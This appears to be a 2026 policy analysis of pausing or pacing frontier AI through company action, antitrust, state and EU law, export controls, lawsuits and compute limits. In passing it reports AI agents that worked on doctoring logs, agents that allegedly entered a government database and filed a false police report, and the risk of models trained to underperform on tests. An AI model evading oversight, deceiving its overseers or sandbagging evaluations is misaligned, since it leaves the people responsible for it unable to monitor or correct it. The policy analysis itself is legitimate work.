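Some campaigners want a safety-minded company to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander attacked this idea in the autumn in a post called *Against SURA* (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees should quit, and countries that share the concern should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, all "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

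Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Most good outcomes would then have to come from Plan C, his name for everything else. In Plan C, the most safety-minded companies build a lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the time to make one system safe. They release it just before the others catch up. A company that stops today will have no lead to use, so Alexander believes unilateral stopping ruins Plan C. He thinks it also makes Plan A less likely. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A will probably fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he expects reasonable versions of unilateral stopping to help with both plans.

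In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that Alexander has picked a weak version of a unilateral pause to argue against. In Irving's version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capability research too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and adapt the definition as others join.

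The option to restart makes a pause worth trying even if other companies are much less likely to follow. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined an 80% chance that things would go well if Anthropic went ahead, and a 60% chance if it dropped out and somebody else went ahead. Suppose that a joint pause would raise the chance to 95%, and that restarting after a failed pause would leave it at 78% because of the lost time. (These two figures are invented.) If Anthropic stopped for good, it would need at least a 57% chance that the others would follow, because 0.57 × 95 + 0.43 × 60 is about 80. If it could restart, it would need only about a 12% chance.

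Irving also disputes the common assumption that promising to stop if rivals stop is strictly easier for a company than promising to stop outright. A company that made the conditional promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. This is a good argument that the promise would be hard to keep, but a weaker argument that it would be hard to obtain, because a company can easily sign a promise that requires nothing of it today. Irving's own plan has some of the same difficulty, since a company that had paused would still have to judge whether its rivals' response was good enough for it to stay paused.

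In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that it amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering call for America to win, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that they will be ahead when the danger comes. His test, taken partly from Alexander's earlier writing, is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way. Plan C does badly on this test because a Chinese developer that trusted itself more than it trusted Anthropic could adopt the plan word for word, and both would then be racing.

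*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he too wants a bargain. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

Much of this argument depends on how large a lead a careful company could have when it mattered. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month, which is shorter than the delay it has just taken. Lifland believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, so even Amodei's 6 to 12 months over China would be far too little. If either is right, Plan C requires solving alignment quickly. A limited pause like Irving's looks like the better choice for such a company, since it risks little and could start something larger. But nobody knows whether rivals would follow, and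 if they didn't, the company would soon resume training.

### Joint action and competition law

Companies could avoid that guesswork by agreeing to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it the same day. Within a week, subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued all four firms, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

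American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own but restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement among the main rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition leaves paying customers with a worse product. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to put safety first, or to companies asking for regulation. As evidence of coordination, they cite the public replies to Amodei and the July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, but if a court decided that they did, executives would have to be careful even about praising each other's restraint.

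Public safety may not be a valid defence under US antitrust law for AI companies that agree to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society said that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

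Amodei expected legal trouble and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that the companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work. A waiver that let them talk would in any case do less than one that let them agree to slow down. The companies have since asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption of the second kind, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whose title gives the administration's response. (A moat, in business, is whatever keeps new competitors out.)

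Other officials have been equally sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and permission to coordinate, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that "there is no world" in which he would grant an antitrust exemption. But the idea has had some support in Congress, where senators sought to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

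*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold safety talks without one. That may well be true of talks about test methods or recent incidents, but the argument is weaker for a joint slowdown, in which the companies would be agreeing to limit what they compete on. The suspicion behind these objections is also reasonable, because an agreement that kept four firms from overtaking one another could protect their profits as well as the public. A government could instead order the slowdown by law, without a private agreement among the companies.

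### Where self-governance falls on the two scales

The effectiveness of self-governance is low. The measured gains from Anthropic's voluntary steps range from days to weeks, and in the Roussel model, a pause by one of two equal competitors does little to lower the risk. The frameworks improve security and testing, but the companies can loosen them when competition gets tougher. A joint slowdown by American companies could achieve more, perhaps enough for a medium rating, but it would last only as long as their lead over China.

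Feasibility is high for the mild steps that companies now take on their own. Only the company's leaders have to agree, no inspector or treaty is needed, and several developers already have frameworks in operation. Stricter steps would be less feasible. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and an agreement among American companies to slow down together currently has low feasibility because it could expose them to legal action, and the officials who might protect them have mostly refused to do so.

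## National and state laws now in force

No government has yet ordered AI companies to slow down together. Existing laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, and some also let officials keep a model off the market. None explicitly lets officials stop a training run.

How far a law restrains a developer depends on whether it covers models used only inside the company, whether it can stop training or block releases, and whether its penalties are large enough to matter. Internal use is important because recursive self-improvement could advance far inside a company that released nothing.

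| Law | Covers purely internal use | Can stop training | Can block a release | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through plans and reports | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on California's model | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yes, with outside audits from 2028 | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
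| EU AI Act | Disputed | No express power | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | No | No | Yes | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Only use by foreign nationals | No | Yes | Fines and up to 20 years in prison |

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, was the template for the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

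A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state keeps these summaries out of the public record.

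SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which used to be voluntary. If a company promises in its framework to halt development at some level of danger, the attorney general can sue it for carrying on. But the company can rewrite the promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking the promises they make.

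The reporting rule has a similar gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would not have met that test. It might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, because the agents worked on ways to doctor the logs. California would then have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally. California relies partly on whistleblowers for that information, and SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

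New York's original law was stricter. The RAISE Act of December 2025 prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted a rewrite based on California's law. The amendment repeals and replaces the original article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It also reduces the penalties and delays enforcement to 1 January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*). New York still allows only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

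Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance, so an outsider will check whether a company does what it says. The audit will help less when a company's framework is weak, since the company can still comply with it fully.

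### How much a fine would hurt

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, about the smallest that could have to pay one. That developer takes in $1 million every 17.5 hours, and one with annual revenue of $20 billion does so every 26 minutes.

The fine alone is too small to deter a company that expects to gain much by breaking the rules. If the smaller company's framework told it to hold back a new model for six weeks, and the delay cost it a tenth of its roughly $58 million in revenue over that time, it would lose about $5.8 million, nearly six times the maximum fine. If it cared only about money, it would release the model and pay the fine. The attorney general could raise the total by proving several violations, and a lawsuit could expose internal documents and drive away staff or customers.

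SB 53 also fines only large developers. A start-up with billions in investment but low sales could train a model above the computing threshold and break the law without being fined. This matters for superintelligence in particular, because a company that worked only on building it might have no other product to sell.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, 3% is €15 million, which is also the fixed amount in the law. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million, and most delays would cost the company less than that.

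### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, demand safeguards, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

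These powers may not cover models still in development. Article 2 of the Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exclusion put such testing outside the law. The Commission could argue that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. This argument is strongest for a model already on sale in Europe and much weaker for one that a company never intends to sell and uses only to build its successors, which is the case that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

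China also mainly regulates what reaches the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to people in mainland China and exempt research and development that stays in-house. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, calls this a state veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. Officials designed the rules largely to control content, so a model could comply and still be dangerous in other ways. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Such standards could apply to training, but the announcement does not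 commit China to limiting it.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

The fastest government intervention so far came from the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The White House pulled that draft after Trump raised concerns about competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive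 Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). By its own terms, the final order does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models it had launched that week. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it received a letter on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also applied inside the United States, because export law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer.

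The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and said that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

On 26 June the government allowed a limited group of American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness, which Amazon researchers had identified. According to DW's description of a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he said that exporting the two models no longer required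 a licence. The government had required one for 18 days, under a different law from the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

OpenAI followed a similar path without a formal order. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The two cases show why a developer might treat a request as an order, but because they occurred within a month, they cannot establish how the system will work in the long run.

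The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In an October Lawfare article, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether companies may still share models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

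Secrecy makes it hard for companies to plan, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry had begun to miss the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats the same status. The James Madison Institute also worries that officials who control a company's route to market can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

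A law could keep the speed and remove much of the uncertainty. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Conner suggests that Congress allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would also be harder to challenge. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute authorizes, although a company that needs its product back on sale may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did.

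The government acted quickly, but the episode shows less about restraining superintelligence than that speed suggests. The government was worried about hacking by users, and its order left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models to develop the next ones. Blocking releases could even mean that the most capable models are used only inside the companies that build them.

### What the courts could do

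The plaintiffs in two lawsuits from November 2026 are asking the courts to act where legislators have not. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, following a formal investigation and a subpoena. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack predictable and "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

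A court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it, a remedy that SB 53 does not provide. Such an order might require better containment and monitoring during tests. An order to stop training altogether would go much further, since the state's complaint concerns the lack of safeguards.

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The complaint lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly gained access to an Australian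 government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

If the nonprofits won, the order would come close to a full pause for the leading American developers. But the nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, and no statute makes building superintelligence illegal. A judge may also hesitate to decide such a large question for the whole industry. Even a successful suit would not bind Chinese developers. If the lawsuit survives long enough, it may achieve more by forcing the companies to disclose documents.

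### Regulatory capture and lost competitiveness

Some critics say that the companies have shaped these laws to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* reports that California considered audits and a "kill switch" for some AI before settling for less. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says that SB 53 became law after significant changes made at the urging of powerful developers, and that Hochul then proposed nearly the same wording for New York. SB 53 states that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires companies to do roughly what they already do will cost them little, and they can point to it when someone proposes a stricter one.

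Regulatory capture can also mean rules that keep out new competitors. There is less evidence of that here, since the revenue threshold exempts small companies from most of the requirements. California's weak template also did not prevent a stronger law in Illinois, which started from that model and added the audits California had dropped.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that regulation will make the United States lose its lead. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. The June episode supports this concern somewhat, because foreign customers who lost Fable overnight have a reason to choose a model that Washington cannot switch off. A published process with deadlines would reduce that problem. The argument is much weaker against the state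 laws, which require documents, reports and audits from companies that spend billions on computing power.

The competitiveness argument applies fully to any law strong enough to slow development, because a country with an equal rival gains little safety by slowing down alone. Answering that argument depends on whether the rival would slow down too, which no domestic law can guarantee.

### Where existing law falls on the two scales

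Existing law rates low on effectiveness. The state laws make it harder for developers to mislead the public and easier for employees to report danger, but a company can comply with all of them while building superintelligence. The EU's power to withdraw models and its larger fines would deserve a medium rating if they clearly covered internal research. Bills that would ban superintelligence or limit the speed of development go further, but none has become law.

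Feasibility is high for disclosure and auditing. SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Illinois's bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to NBC News figures cited by the blog anintent. These laws are fairly easy to administer because the companies do most of the work, though New York and Illinois have yet to enforce theirs. Feasibility is about medium for a power to block releases. The EU has written one into law and the United States has improvised one, but officials still have to decide which models are too dangerous to release, and in June the government and the developer could not agree on whether a single flaw made a model too dangerous.

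## Proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development

A government could slow AI development without banning it by rationing the compute that developers use to build new capabilities, or by making them wait before using a new model in their own research. Interest in such rules grew in autumn 2026, although few people agreed on what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that this vagueness does harm, because opponents attack things that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

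Leicht divides the possible rules into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. Input limits restrict what goes into research, such as compute. Safety gates hold a model back until its developer has shown it is safe enough, so they are a kind of conditional pause. Speed limits restrict how quickly one generation of models can lead to the next.

### Rationing compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is the most detailed plan for American law. Its simplest option is a temporary halt to capability gains, both in the models a company sells and in those it keeps for itself. The government could enforce the halt by requiring companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. Auditors would then only have to check what the chips were doing, and companies would have no spare chips to train a frontier model. Companies could still stockpile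 AI-generated data for later training, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

This version of a halt also leaves no compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to allow some, but auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and the two often overlap. The project therefore treats the halt as a stopgap until the government can administer a more flexible rule.

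That rule would set minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Companies could spend the remaining 5% on making their models more capable. By comparison, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a developer going at full speed spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, which leaves 45% for customers.

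| Use of compute | Full speed | Temporary halt | Minimum shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 45 | 100 | 70 |
| Safety research | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Capability research | 50 | 0 | 5 |

Under the minimum shares, capability research would lose nine-tenths of its compute. The effective cut would be smaller, because some published safety research would also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this research would add the equivalent of 5 units of capability research to the 5 that remain, for a total of 10.

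Research would slow by a smaller proportion than the cut in its compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. With models of the same ability, a cut from 50 units to 5 would leave research at about 32% of its former speed, and a cut to 10 would leave it at about 45%. The rule also loosens as the company buys more chips. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan also assumes, 5% of the total will exceed the original 50 units after about 20 months. A regulator that wanted to keep research slow would have to keep lowering the percentage.

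Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. They would have to watch for inference that only appeared to serve customers. A developer could sell inference to a friendly company, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The developer could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh, but it prefers auditors.

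For the safety share, the auditors would mainly check that a company had published its code and results. They would not need to decide which research counts as safety, because a company that secretly used the share for capabilities would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. However, researchers might avoid realistic experiments on the company's newest methods, since publication would reveal them. The proposal therefore allows some redactions and starts with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to work.

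The government would also test the companies' internal models and adjust the shares if capabilities rose too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on research tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

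### Waiting before a model may do research

A waiting period restricts which models can help with a company's research, without limiting its compute. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would need to know when each model finished training and what the company was using it for. The model's use is harder to check, because somebody has to decide whether a given task counts as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but companies could mislabel other research to qualify. Under the proposal, the exemptions would be dropped if they proved too easy to abuse.

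A waiting period slows research a lot when AI is improving quickly, because researchers have to use a nine-month-old model that is much weaker than the newest one. It has little effect when progress is slow, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have little reason to object. A waiting period also prevents a new model from helping to design its successor while people are still finding out how it behaves, which makes it harder for the model to sabotage the research or pass on its own goals.

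In November, Amodei proposed a shorter waiting period as one of five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company, like those that Anthropic has agreed to host, would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
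4. A speed limit would stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen this period substantially.
5. The government would pace the frontier. Amodei prefers to do this by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The first three principles would mostly give officials the information they need to enforce the other two. Letting the government block training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, would be the larger change from existing law. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure the risk well, but would still rather give the government this power than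 leave the decision to the companies.

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the effect builds up over successive models. These figures are medians from a wide range of results. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the waiting period by upgrading its models in many small steps.

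In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) get a similar result using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that this proposal would not.

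All of these estimates depend on how quickly AI learns to do research well. The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth doing, will improve rapidly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the project's model so that one part of that judgement, knowing whether a gain on a test will be of real use, improves six times more slowly. This change moves the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. If progress is that much slower, a waiting period will probably delay it by less, but will also be less urgent. Both versions assume that compute grows at a fixed rate, so neither accounts for companies buying more or fewer chips in response to a rule.

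### A California bill with both limits

On 8 December 2026 Josh Becker, a California state senator, introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a limit on the share of compute used for research with a waiting period. The two are meant to complement each other, because a compute limit slows research at once and a waiting period has more effect when AI is doing most of the work. Both would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways. The bill's strength will depend mainly on the maximum share of compute and the length of the wait, which it does not yet specify.

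Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but their paper *Analyzing SB 27* lists several ways around it. The most serious is that the rules cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Methods are improving so fast that a new model below that limit may be better than the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months. The company could therefore do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. It could also leave some of the research to start-ups, which could use its latest models without waiting, and then try to get the results back.

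Enforcement would start slowly too. Developers would have to report how they divided their compute, but they could choose how to measure it, and independent checks would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill leaves that percentage blank as well. A fine of $1 million a day would cost a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion less than 2% of that revenue.

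Lifland and colleagues think the bill could, "quite optimistically", provide about a year of extra time. They also worry that it would start too late, because they expect AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive in 2027, with the earliest of their median forecasts in May. They recommend removing the exemption for smaller models, which would close the largest gap but bring far more models under the rules.

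### Whether slowing down would let China catch up

American limits would bind only American developers, so a foreign rival could use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are 4 to 8 months behind. It expects they would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of their progress comes from American work. Chinese developers use algorithms that American companies discovered, and they train their own models on the outputs of better American models, a technique called distillation.

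Gan builds this idea into a model of a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns or takes from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so diffusion slows as the follower gets closer.

Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and both gain 5 points of capability a month, so the gap is 30 points. The follower gets 1 of its 5 points from its own research and 4 from diffusion. (These are round numbers close to Gan's.) If the leader halts, the follower at first continues at 5 points a month, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. When the gap is 15 points, diffusion supplies only 2 points a month and the follower gains 3. Near the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and gains little more than 1. Closing the gap takes about 12 months, instead of the six it would have taken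 at the original speed.

In general, the catch-up time is (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader halts. In the example, δ is 4/30 and u is 4, which gives 12.1 months.

The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Gan calculates that, for this figure to hold, diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured the true share. If Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research, a halt would give the United States little more than its original lead of about six months.

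A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's model, this takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute, so the 5% that the minimum shares allow is enough. But the lead still shrinks, and when it is smallest, the follower could catch up in 4.5 months if the leader halted.

### Why some limits could increase the danger

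The follower could also cause a catastrophe, so staying ahead does not make the world safe. To compare the danger under different rules, Gan models takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and half of the capability gains come in the last three. Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a more capable one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and its discoveries continue to protect later models.

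If the leader used 5% of its compute for capability research, it would take about 33 months to get through takeoff, according to Gan's equations. That is a delay of more than a year, much longer than the few months Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait, though the two estimates come from different models. For each rule, the table shows the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if the leader adopts the rule and the follower continues at full speed.

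| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No rule | 80% |
| 12-month halt, with research compute moved to safety | 29% |
| 12-month halt, with all compute serving customers | 71% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers, with capability research unchanged | 57% |
| Waiting period before models may do research | 87% |

These results are a serious problem for the simplest halt, in which all the compute goes to customers, because the leader learns much less about safety while the follower catches up. Moving the research compute to safety instead makes the halt far more useful, but auditors would then have to decide what counts as safety research. Raising the safety share without a halt also reduces the danger considerably, and the leader keeps its full lead.

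A waiting period increases the danger in this model. Without the follower, it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But it slows the leader most in the late stages, when models are most capable. The follower then draws close, and Gan assumes that it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. As a result, the world has two sets of very dangerous models for longer. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader at the same stage, and the chance of catastrophe is even higher, at 97%.

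The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in slowing down late, because the danger is greatest then and AI can contribute most to safety research. This is a good argument if a country's rival slows down too, or is too far behind to benefit. Gan's result suggests that a long waiting period is a bad choice for a country whose rival is close and will not slow down.

The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by defending the world against the other's models. This assumption favours finishing quickly. If the follower's models remain dangerous until it finishes as well, the minimum shares do better than the halt, but catastrophe remains likely under both. The chance is 99% with no rule, 94% with the 12-month halt and safety research, and 86% with the minimum shares.

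Little evidence supports the percentages. Gan chose the numbers so that takeoff at full speed, with no rival, would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, again following an example from the AI Futures Project. The model is more useful for showing why the timing of a slowdown matters, and why a rule that works well in one country can do badly once there is a rival.

### How much a slowdown would also slow China

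Supporters of domestic limits reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer discoveries to copy. Gan's model already includes this effect as diffusion, which shrinks as the gap does. The waiting period still increases the danger, so the reply only weakens the objection.

The reply would be stronger if the United States made its technology harder to copy. According to Gan, halving the rate of diffusion would increase the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting its access to chips, would increase it to 13.5. Better security also matters because a rival that can steal finished models could take the ones the United States builds by racing ahead. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing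 down while quickly improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most.

American companies could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. That makes a domestic slowdown less risky, if the government notices in time, but it also limits the benefit to roughly a year. Lifland thinks many years are needed, so he considers an agreement with China probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that it is serious about negotiating. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wants companies to slow down, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

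### Where speed limits fall on the two scales

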